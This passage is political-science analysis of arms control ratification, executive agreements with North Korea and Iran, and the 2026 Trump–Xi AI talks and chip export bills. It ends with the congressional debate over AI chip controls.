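In a call on 9 April 1996, Clinton complained that Russia's negotiators had taken a position that guaranteed stalemate. Yeltsin said he had given no such instructions and would "try to figure out who has invented our new positions" (White House's *President's Discussion with Yeltsin on Chornobyl, CTBT, ABM/TMD* (1996)). Twelve days later in Moscow, Clinton offered Yeltsin a new map of the flank zone. By Clinton's account, it would more than double the equipment Russia could keep in the original flank. Clinton also told Yeltsin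 that a deal in May would be very well timed for him (White House's *POTUS-Yeltsin One-on-One* (1996)). Yeltsin accepted, and agreed to move 212 armoured vehicles out of a base at Novorossiysk.

Negotiators from all 30 member countries finished the agreement at the end of May. RFE/RL reported that Russia got three more years to comply and could keep more equipment in the North Caucasus and next to Estonia and Latvia, which worried its neighbours.

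American fear of a Communist victory probably made Clinton more eager to settle before the election, but Yeltsin's main leverage was that Russia had kept its forces in the Caucasus. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It*, NATO had begun to give way in September 1995, once it became clear that Russia would not reduce its forces there.

None of this secured ratification of START II. At the April meeting, Clinton asked Yeltsin to press the Duma after the election so the two governments could complete ratification by October. Yeltsin said he would try to do it even sooner. He won the election in July, but the deputies reacted very negatively when the American defense secretary, William Perry, spoke to the Duma in October.

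The loans were side payments to the wrong person, because money that helped Yeltsin beat the Communists gave Communist deputies no reason to support his treaty. His political weakness also hurt Russia's bid to become a full member of the G7 that summer. Clinton told him there was no consensus for it, and Yeltsin said he understood that there were "doubts due to possible election results".

### The Helsinki terms

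At their Helsinki meeting on 20–21 March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin tried to address the deputies' complaints. In *The Arms Control Agenda At the Helsinki Summit*, Mendelsohn and Cerniello explain the purpose of most of the terms.

| Complaint in the Duma | What the presidents agreed |
|---|---|
| Russia could not afford to scrap and replace its missiles by January 2003 | Move the deadline to the end of 2007 |
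| Russia would have to build hundreds of missiles to stay equal at 3,500 warheads | Negotiate a START III treaty with a limit of 2,000–2,500 |
| The Americans could put stored warheads back on their missiles | Include the destruction of warheads in START III |
| Defences against shorter-range missiles might also stop long-range ones | Limit the targets used in tests, and ban interceptors in space |

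The later deadline was a small concession by the Americans. Russia still had to deactivate the banned missiles by the end of 2003, for example by removing their warheads, so it gained five years to scrap them but only about one more year to keep them in service. The Russians had also asked for limits on the speed, number and location of interceptors used against shorter-range missiles, but they got none of these.

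Yeltsin and Clinton each used his legislature as an excuse. According to the White House's *Morning Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), Yeltsin asked for a private promise that NATO would not admit former Soviet republics in the near future. Without it, he said, the Duma would attach a condition cancelling Russia's planned agreement with NATO if any of them joined. Clinton answered that Congress would find out about even a private promise and pass a resolution invalidating the agreement. He said he would rather the Duma added its condition.

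Yeltsin had also said that he could not push START II in the Duma without a deal on missile defence. According to his script for the meeting, Clinton was to reply that if this was true, he could not announce the later deadline or the START III limits, and that without a deal he risked "new assaults from my Congress" on the ABM Treaty itself. Yeltsin's domestic constraints gained him little on NATO or missile defence because Clinton could cite constraints of his own. They did help him on the deadline and the warhead limit, where the Americans had less to lose.

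But the new deadline needed a second Senate vote, because the Senate had approved a treaty with a deadline of 2003. The new agreements on missile defence also needed a Senate vote, and Republicans in Congress attacked them within days, even though they mostly followed the American position. House Speaker Newt Gingrich and two colleagues said the agreements would put American soldiers' lives "in jeopardy".

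Walkling reports in *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* that the Senate unanimously approved the agreement on Russia's flanks in May. But senators used that vote to make Clinton promise to submit to the Senate any agreement that added countries to the ABM Treaty. He was negotiating one under which Russia and three other former Soviet republics would take the Soviet Union's place. Some Republicans thought the ABM Treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union broke up, and did not want to revive it. The flank agreement, a concession Yeltsin had won in 1996, thus gave the Senate a way to put the ABM Treaty at risk.

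The Congressional Research Service found that opinion in the Duma became more favourable to START II after the two governments signed the formal documents in September 1997. Yeltsin's officials could now argue that scrapping the missiles would cost nothing extra, because they would be worn out by 2007 anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *The Arms Control Spree At The Helsinki Summit* had been too pessimistic in predicting that the new deadline would only confirm the Duma critics' suspicion that the treaty was flawed.

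### Iraq and Kosovo

Yeltsin resubmitted the treaty in April 1998, but that month he also forced the Duma to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by refusing to work on Yeltsin's other priorities. In June the organizers of a briefing on START II expected more than 150 deputies, but fewer than 50 came. Clinton had refused to go to Moscow for a summit until the Duma ratified the treaty, but he went in September, during a financial crisis that had brought down Kiriyenko's government.

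The crisis unexpectedly improved the treaty's prospects. The new prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, brought Communists into his cabinet, including Yuri Maslyukov, who had overseen the Soviet defence industry. Maslyukov had warned Communist deputies in June that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010. In November he and Primakov lobbied for the treaty at a closed Duma hearing. Pikayev, a former adviser to the Duma's defence committee, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *START II* (1998) that the chances of approval were higher than ever.

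Maslyukov resembled the endorser in the model of Kreps and colleagues, a specialist whose support reassures legislators who distrust the president. But he also linked ratification to new IMF loans, and Pikayev reported that this might lose votes. Some deputies wanted to reject the treaty because they thought that would free Russia from the IMF.

Pikayev expected a vote on 18 or 25 December. On 16 December the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq, and the Duma put the treaty aside. In January 1999 the United States announced that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty so it could build a national missile defence. Primakov tried again in March, and the Duma's leaders scheduled a debate for 2 April, but they cancelled it after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo on 24 March.

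The bombing made a vote for any American-backed treaty hard to defend, even though it did not change what START II would do to either arsenal. It explains the two missed dates better than it explains the whole delay. The Communists had already put off the debate in early December because they wanted a law guaranteeing money for Russia's nuclear forces. The Duma could have returned to the treaty in the summer of 1999, after the Kosovo war ended in June, but by then Yeltsin had dismissed Primakov's government and the treaty had lost its best advocates.

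### The Duma's conditions

The Communists lost seats in the December 1999 elections, and Yeltsin resigned on New Year's Eve. His successor, Vladimir Putin, had a reputation for toughness and good relations with the military. On 14 April 2000, less than three weeks after he won the presidential election, the Duma approved START II by 288 votes to 131, with 226 needed, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russian Ratification of START II* (2000). The upper house approved it five days later by 122 votes to 15.

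The Helsinki terms had been available for three years without a vote on the treaty, so the change of president and the new Duma probably did more than the terms to get it approved. The terms still mattered, since the version the deputies approved included the 2007 deadline, and many of them were counting on START III to correct the treaty's faults.

The deputies also attached conditions, which the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* gives in full. Russia could withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty, or if NATO put nuclear weapons in its new member states. The president had to consult parliament about the treaty's future if there was no START III by the end of 2003. Most importantly, Russia would not complete ratification until the United States had ratified the new deadline and the 1997 agreements on missile defence.

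One of those agreements made Russia and three other republics parties to the ABM Treaty. To bring START II into force, the Senate would therefore have had to endorse the ABM Treaty when many senators wanted to be rid of it. Clinton never submitted the agreements. Nobody can be certain that the Senate would have rejected them, but there is evidence beyond Clinton's failure to submit them. In March 1999 senators had voted 97–3 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as technically possible. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000) thought the Senate was unlikely to approve any agreement that restricted such a defence, and that Russia would undoubtedly reject an agreement without restrictions.

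Opponents in Washington suspected that the Duma's conditions were a trick. The Heritage Foundation's *Accept No Russian Conditions to Start II Treaty* argues that setting unacceptable conditions is one way to defeat a treaty, and that sceptics in the Duma had asked for many of these. Some deputies may have hoped the Senate would refuse them, but the conditions also won votes for the treaty. Roman Popkovich, who had replaced Rokhlin as chairman of the defence committee, opposed the treaty as it stood in 1998 but thought conditions could meet his concerns.

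The conditions also made approval less politically risky for Putin. Russia did not have to scrap anything under START II unless the Senate acted, and Washington would take the blame if the Senate did not. Bleek (2000) notes in *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* that ratification put extra pressure on the Americans while they were trying to change the ABM Treaty.

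### How delay undid the votes

The Senate approved START II in 1996 and the Duma approved it in 2000, but on different terms. The Senate's version had the old deadline and left the United States free to reject any new agreement on missile defence, while the Duma's had the new deadline and required the United States to accept several.

Suppose each legislature has a one-in-four chance of being willing to approve a treaty in any given year, regardless of what the other does. Over seven years, the chance that both are willing at least once, though not necessarily in the same year, is about 75 percent. That is enough for ratification if the terms stay fixed and the first vote still counts when the second comes. If the terms keep changing, both legislatures have to be willing in the same year, and the chance falls to about 36 percent.

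These odds are invented, and real legislatures respond to each other. But the Senate's 87 votes for START II did lose most of their value once Clinton and Yeltsin changed the treaty's timetable. They changed it mainly because of the delay, which by 1997 had left Russia fewer than six of the original ten years to make its cuts.

The Duma's objections to START II grew as it delayed the vote. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Arms Control* (1997), Russian critics after 1994 focused on American missile defences, the cost of the cuts and the Americans' greater ability to rebuild their forces. By 1996 they had added NATO's expansion, and they later added the bombing of Iraq and Yugoslavia. Some events helped the treaty, as the financial crisis brought Maslyukov into government and the 1999 elections weakened the Communists. But by the time the Duma was ready to vote, the US Senate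 had moved further away from the ABM Treaty.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty three weeks earlier.

The Moscow Treaty did not ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads, so the United States lost the part of START II that had mattered most to it. START II's opponents in the Duma got much of what they wanted, because Russia kept its ten-warhead missiles and the United States agreed to deep cuts anyway. The deputies had also tried to use their vote to save the ABM Treaty, but failed.

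## Agreements made without a Senate vote

While START II waited for votes in two legislatures, President Clinton was carrying out another nuclear deal that no legislature had approved. American and North Korean negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994, and by the end of November international inspectors had confirmed that North Korea had frozen its plutonium production. Most American commitments are also made without a Senate vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), treaties have made up less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the Second World War era.

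Skipping the Senate vote enlarges the win-set because the president no longer needs 67 senators' votes. But it also leaves foreign governments unsure whether the next president will keep the promise.

### Four kinds of commitment

| Form | Who must consent | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, then the president | In practice, the president | After the notice period in the text |
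| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house, before or after signing | The president, though lawyers dispute this for deals approved after signing; only Congress can repeal the laws that carry it out | After the notice period in the text |
| Agreement on the president's authority alone | The president | The president | After the notice period in the text |
| Political commitment | The president | The president | At once |

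Treaties, congressional-executive agreements and sole executive agreements are all binding under international law. Both houses of Congress authorize or approve a congressional-executive agreement by majority vote, while a president makes a sole executive agreement under the president's own constitutional powers. A president can also base an agreement on an earlier treaty that the Senate approved. A political commitment is an understanding that neither side intends to be legally binding. Presidents say they can make political commitments without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

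The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, presidents consistently acted with Congress or the Senate to leave treaties in the nineteenth century, but have usually acted alone since Franklin Roosevelt's time. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right, and a court did the same when 32 members of the House challenged Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

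Congress has had little success in slowing presidents' withdrawal from international agreements. In 2019 it required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. Nevitt and Patel (2026) recount in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that the Justice Department's lawyers said this requirement interfered with the president's exclusive authority. The legal scholar Harold Koh would require about as much consent for leaving an agreement as for joining it, a rule no court has adopted. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), he argued that Congress should have a part even in ending a political agreement like the Iran deal.

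How quickly a president can leave an agreement therefore depends more on its text than on who approved it. Bush left the ABM Treaty after six months' notice, although the Senate had approved it. Congress never voted on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's terms kept the United States in it for more than three years after Trump announced in June 2017 that he was leaving. A government worried about the next American president might do better to ask for a long notice period than for a Senate vote, although a president could break the rules and ignore the notice period.

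### What Congress requires for arms limits

Arms control has had its own rule since 1961. Under section 2573 of title 22 of the US Code, nobody in the government may "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with an act of Congress. This is why Nixon sent the Interim Agreement of 1972 to both houses.

The rule has two large gaps. It covers only limits on American forces, so it did not apply to the North Korean and Iranian deals, which limited the other country's nuclear programme. It also may not cover political commitments, which arguably do not "obligate" anyone. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, but there was no agreement between them for senators to vote on.

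Senators can still insist on a vote if enough of them care. In March 2002 Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, who rarely agreed, told the administration that any significant limit on long-range warheads had to be set by treaty. George W. Bush had said months earlier that he did not need a written agreement with Putin, but he submitted the Moscow Treaty to the Senate.

For non-binding deals in general, Congress has asked only to be informed. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* explains that the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required presidents to report binding agreements they had not sent to the Senate, but the State Department's rules left out non-binding ones. A Senate committee report in the Congressional Record (2022) called the act "highly-limited and long-outdated", and Congress amended it that year. The secretary of state must now send congressional leaders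 and the two foreign affairs committees the text of important non-binding instruments every month, along with the legal authority for each. The secretary must also publish many of them.

An instrument counts if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks for it in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) points out some weaknesses in the act, which exempts anything done under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and does not clearly cover oral understandings. Many understandings about weapons would fall under that exemption. In June 2026 Congress's audit agency told the State Department to report more promptly and completely, and the publisher of the website *Lawfare* is suing the department over late and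 missing texts.

Even if reporting were perfect, Congress would have no vote, and it usually receives the text after the deal is done. Reporting still matters because members learn what they are funding, and Congress can weaken an agreement it never approved by withholding the money.

### Fuel oil for North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. In return, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two modern reactors, less suitable for making bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States and North Korea also promised to reduce barriers to trade within three months.

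The deal was a political commitment, and Clinton limited what he promised. In a letter to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, he said he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors. If the project failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would try to supply the reactors from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Schmidt had protected himself in much the same way at Bonn in 1978, when he promised only to propose a stimulus.

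Eighteen days after the signing, the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. Many of them thought Clinton had given in to blackmail. But they did not try to end the deal outright, probably because they would have been responsible for what happened next. In June 1994 the Pentagon had been preparing options for bombing Yongbyon, and nobody wanted to go back to that.

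Congress kept the deal short of money. The Pentagon paid about $5 million from emergency funds for the first 50,000 tonnes of oil, so a full year's supply would cost around $50 million. Congress provided about $22 million for 1996 and $25 million for 1997. Clinton had requested roughly these amounts because he did not want a fight he might lose and hoped other governments would pay the rest, but they mostly did not. By 1998 the consortium was tens of millions of dollars in debt, oil was arriving late and North Korea was threatening to restart its nuclear work.

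That August North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan, and American intelligence suspected it of building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. In October Congress split the next year's $35 million into two payments. Before the first, Clinton had to certify that North Korea was keeping to the Agreed Framework and not diverting aid. Before the second, he had to certify progress on missiles and an agreement about the suspected site. Congress also made him appoint a senior official to review the whole policy, and he chose his former defense secretary, William Perry.

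These conditions also helped American negotiators by giving them a believable reason to insist on seeing Kumchang-ri, as Schelling would have predicted. In May 1999 North Korea let the Americans in, and they found empty tunnels. Clinton could also waive the conditions by declaring the payments vital to national security, so Congress had made continuing the deal embarrassing but not impossible.

The other American commitments also fell behind schedule, and Congress was only partly to blame. Clinton made token changes to trade sanctions in January 1995 but did not lift most trade restrictions until June 2000. He could have done more on his own authority, but he feared the reaction in Congress. The consortium first poured concrete for a reactor in August 2002, a few months before the reactor was due to be finished. South Korea and Japan were paying for most of that project. The delays came largely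 from arguments about the reactor's South Korean design and from North Korea's behaviour, such as landing commandos in the South from a submarine in 1996.

Meanwhile, North Korea was cheating more seriously. The Agreed Framework committed it to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials about the enrichment programme. The Americans said the officials admitted to it, which North Korea denied. In November the consortium stopped the oil shipments at Washington's urging. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted its reactor soon after.

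Congress may have contributed to North Korea's cheating, since late oil deliveries and continuing sanctions gave the North Korean government a reason to keep another option open. But late oil does not explain a secret programme that would have been useful to North Korea even if the Americans had paid on time. There was also no shortage of money by the end, as Congress provided about $90 million for the consortium in 2002, more than in any earlier year.

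I would put more weight on the change of president, but Bush too had a real violation to point to. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who wanted to end the deal, recalled in his memoir that the intelligence on enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for". The evidence that North Korea had started an enrichment programme was good, though American intelligence agencies later became less sure how far it had got in 2002. If Bush had wanted to save the freeze, he could have kept the oil shipments going while arguing about uranium. But he had no political stake in the deal, and no Republican senator had ever voted for it.

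### Iran and the 34 senators

By March 2015 the United States and five other powers were close to a deal under which Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that he was not negotiating a "legally binding plan". When a congressman asked him that July why the deal was not a treaty, Kerry replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

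Tom Cotton of Arkansas drafted an open letter to Iran's leaders, which he and 46 other Republican senators published on 9 March. They wrote that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while many of them might stay for decades. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and said that revoking the deal would violate international law.

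The 47 hostile senators were enough to block a treaty, which takes 34 votes. In an ordinary two-level game, Obama could have used their hostility to demand better terms from Iran. But he did not plan to ask for their consent, so they could not make him refuse a concession. They could only make his promise look temporary, which gave Iran a reason to want the deal's benefits early.

Members of both parties wanted some say, and in May Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98–1 in the Senate and 400–25 in the House. It is what the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* calls a "report-and-wait" law. Obama had to submit any nuclear deal with Iran to Congress, whether or not it was binding, and could not relax statutory sanctions while Congress reviewed it. The review normally lasted 30 days, or 60 if the deal arrived in the summer. If Congress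 then passed a resolution of disapproval, he would lose the power to waive those sanctions.

However, Obama could veto such a resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. A treaty needs 67 senators, but the deal would survive with the support of 34 senators or 146 members of the House. In the earlier example, where senators' limits are evenly spread, this moves the limit on what can pass from 34 to 67.

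The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gave Congress a delay, the documents and a public debate, but very little chance of blocking the deal. Without the act, Obama could have gone ahead with no review, because existing sanctions laws already let him waive most of the penalties. Critics said that Congress had turned the Constitution upside down, but that is true only if Obama would otherwise have needed a treaty.

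The negotiators finished the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in Vienna on 14 July. Iran would put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Six days later the UN Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously, before Congress had voted, which annoyed several senators. Obama spent the summer lobbying Democrats in Congress to support it. In August he wrote to Jerrold Nadler, a Jewish congressman from New York, promising more military help for Israel and continued pressure on Iran, and Nadler announced his support.

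By early September Obama had his 34 senators, and he ended up with 42. Ending a debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so those 42 were enough to keep the resolution from coming to a vote. An attempt to end debate failed by 58–42 on 10 September, and two more failed the following week. The House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269–162. The deal took effect even though majorities in both houses had opposed it and no Republican supported it.

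### The withdrawal and a second deal

Obama lifted American sanctions through presidential orders and through waivers that lasted between 120 days and a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump could bring the sanctions back without persuading anyone, by revoking Obama's orders and letting the waivers run out.

Congress had a chance to act before Trump did. In October 2017 he refused to make a regular certification that the review act required, which opened a 60-day period in which Congress could restore sanctions by simple majorities, but it did not. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had opposed the deal in 2015 but now wanted to enforce it, since Iran had already received much of its money. Rejecting the deal in 2015 would have kept the sanctions coalition together, but leaving it in 2017 would break with the allies and free Iran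 from the deal's limits.

Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions in two stages by November. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then began to exceed them.

Making the Iran deal a treaty would probably not have been enough to stop Trump from leaving it, since he left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Broad Republican support in the Senate might have stopped him. To get 67 votes, Obama would have needed at least 21 Republicans even if every Democrat had supported him, and a Republican president would have found it harder to attack a deal that a large part of his own party had voted for. But too few Republicans would have voted in 2015 for any terms that Iran was likely to accept.

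The review act was still in force in June 2026, when Trump made his own agreement with Iran to end the war that the United States and Israel had started in February. Iran promised to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during further talks and repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The United States promised immediate waivers for Iranian oil exports. According to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026), senators of both parties said the law required a review of any nuclear deal. Lindsey Graham, a Republican hawk, wanted Vice President J.D. Vance to come and defend the agreement. The Democrat Chris Murphy called the reported terms "essentially a surrender" but said he would support them because he thought the war was going worse every day.

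The White House sent Congress the three-page text on 18 June, a day after the signing. Four days later the Treasury allowed sales of Iranian oil, although the act bars such relief for 30 days. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, argues in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that this appears to have broken the law. He adds that the administration had not sent the certification and the verification report the act requires, and seemed to be relying on an unpublished Justice Department opinion.

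Nobody was in a good position to stop the waivers. Days earlier, Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* had predicted that a lawsuit would probably fail because few people could show that the waivers had harmed them, and that Congress would need veto-proof majorities to act. Obama had waited for the review to end before issuing his own waivers. The State Department has since listed the memorandum among its non-binding instruments, so a future president can drop it as easily as Trump dropped the previous agreement.

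### Do votes make promises last?

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make international promises more credible. If legislators take part, the negotiator and the foreign government learn before signing what the legislators will accept. Legislators who have approved a deal are also more likely to pass the laws and budgets it needs. One of her tests was the European single market, where countries such as Denmark, whose parliaments closely supervised European policy, did better at turning the common rules into national law.

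Martin also doubted that presidents use executive agreements to escape a hostile Senate. If they did, the share of agreements made as treaties should fall when the opposition is strong in the Senate, but she did not find that pattern. In later work she suggested that presidents choose treaties for their most valuable agreements because accepting a difficult vote shows that they are serious.

Critics have attacked different parts of Martin's argument. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that an agreement approved by both houses is a more reliable promise than a treaty, since the same vote can change domestic law, while a treaty often needs further legislation that may never come. Another problem is that Martin counted only treaties and executive agreements, so her figures would miss cases where a president avoided the Senate with a political commitment. The Agreed Framework and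 the Iran deal are exactly the cases someone would cite to argue that presidents evade the Senate.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) is the best-known evidence on how long agreements last. He used survival analysis, a method doctors use to compare how long patients live. Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for factors such as which president had made them. He attributes the difference to the political effort needed to get the Senate's consent.

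The study measures an agreement's life by how long it stays in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list, as Barbara Koremenos (2019) notes in a response. An agreement can leave that list because it has done its job, and it can stay there for years while both sides ignore it. Presidents may also send the Senate the agreements that were going to last anyway, in which case the vote would indicate durability rather than cause it. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, asks why anyone uses treaties when an easier near-substitute exists, and compares them to a $2,000 kitchen knife from a company that also sells a similar one for $100. The list omits political commitments, so the study cannot be used to measure how much less durable they are.

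A foreign government should care how long a deal is likely to last. Suppose country B loses 6 points by carrying out a deal at the start and gains 2 points for every year that country A keeps its side. If B expects the deal to last ten years, it gains 14 points overall. If B expects A's next president to withdraw after two years, it loses 2 points overall and should refuse. A can rescue the deal by offering more at the beginning, or by letting B take steps that are easy to reverse.

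Both deals show signs of this. North Korea froze its plants in 1994 but did not have to finish dismantling them until the new reactors were complete. Iran stored most of its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them. These terms also made it easier for each country to resume its nuclear work when the deal collapsed.

Clinton and Obama may still have been right to go without a vote. Neither could have got 67 senators, so each had to choose between a fragile deal and no deal. North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and Iran kept to its limits for more than three. But the next negotiation was harder. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the Iran deal in 2021 and 2022, the Iranians asked for a guarantee that no later president would walk out again, and his officials told them he could not give one.

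## The 2026 Trump–Xi talks on AI and the US Congress

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed artificial intelligence (AI) each time. By early December their governments had agreed to keep talking about it and to set up a channel for handling accidents, but neither leader had accepted a specific limit on what his country could build. Meanwhile, Congress was close to banning the sale to China of chips that Trump might have offered in return for such a limit.

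The chips matter because companies train and run the most capable AI models on many thousands of them at a time. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones.

### What the leaders agreed

| Meeting | What both governments put in writing on AI | What one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No agreement | The two sides discussed shared safety standards |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, and an AI dialogue in November | The leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" (White House) |
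| Shenzhen, November | No published terms for any guardrails | Some "joint guardrails" are needed (Trump); humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (US Treasury secretary); AI should stay "always under human control" (China) |

Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the Beijing meeting produced talk of cooperating on safety standards but no agreement. The US trade representative said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed American controls on chip exports.

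The two governments made their only written commitments on AI in September. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a channel for AI-related incidents, a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. China's statement was one page long and gave few details. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

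After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the two sides described the outcome differently. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). BigGo Finance called them "minimum" guardrails in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had included this in a written statement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026), and neither had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

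Xi had made a narrower promise to Joe Biden in November 2024, when the White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but it is harder to hold anyone to, because "involved" can describe an officer who approves each strike or one who approves a list of a thousand targets and then stops supervising.

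Congress may never receive a text, since the law on reporting non-binding agreements does not clearly cover oral ones.

### From the H200 to Blackwell

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, although Biden let Nvidia sell weaker versions there. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. He did not allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer.

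Stan reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. That would have allowed as many as 750,000 chips. But Chinese customs blocked them, and in July an American trade official said very few had arrived. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed chips in China in the quarter it reported on 17 November. Nvidia also said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026).

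Trump has not approved Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, but he has said he expects to allow it eventually. He told Fox News in Shenzhen that "in two or three years, I'll say, go do the Blackwells", because Nvidia would have something better by then (ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026)). On 1 December he played down calls for tighter controls on the chips (Stanciuc's *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (2026)). In remarks about two even newer Nvidia chips, he also said that China should not get the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026)). These statements are consistent if he means to keep China a generation or two behind, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder which one to rely on.

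Trump's own officials also added restrictions on advanced chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian companies during an investigation into whether chips had reached China illegally, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

### Three bills in the defence act

Members of both parties want to take some of these decisions away from the president. They have attached three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

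The AI Overwatch Act, by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would stop companies selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains that it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries' data centres.

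The Chip Security Act, by the Republican Tom Cotton, would require a way to locate advanced chips after they leave the United States. A House committee voted 42–0 in March to approve a similar bill. The MATCH Act, by the Republican Pete Ricketts and three colleagues from both parties, would press Dutch and Japanese suppliers to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to Chinese chipmakers. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to bring their rules into line before the United States applied its own controls to the suppliers. After negotiations, the bill's sponsors agreed that suppliers could still service some machines in China with American permission.

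In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's backing, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. Companies tried again this year. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a September letter from industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. The groups argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology" would put off foreign buyers. Anthropic did not join the lobbying against the bills. The Dutch government objected to them on behalf of ASML, the country's main manufacturer of chipmaking machines. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the conservative columnist Tiahrt (2026) also wanted the chip controls left out of the defence bill.

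The Chinese embassy condemned the bills in July. Its spokesman said that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

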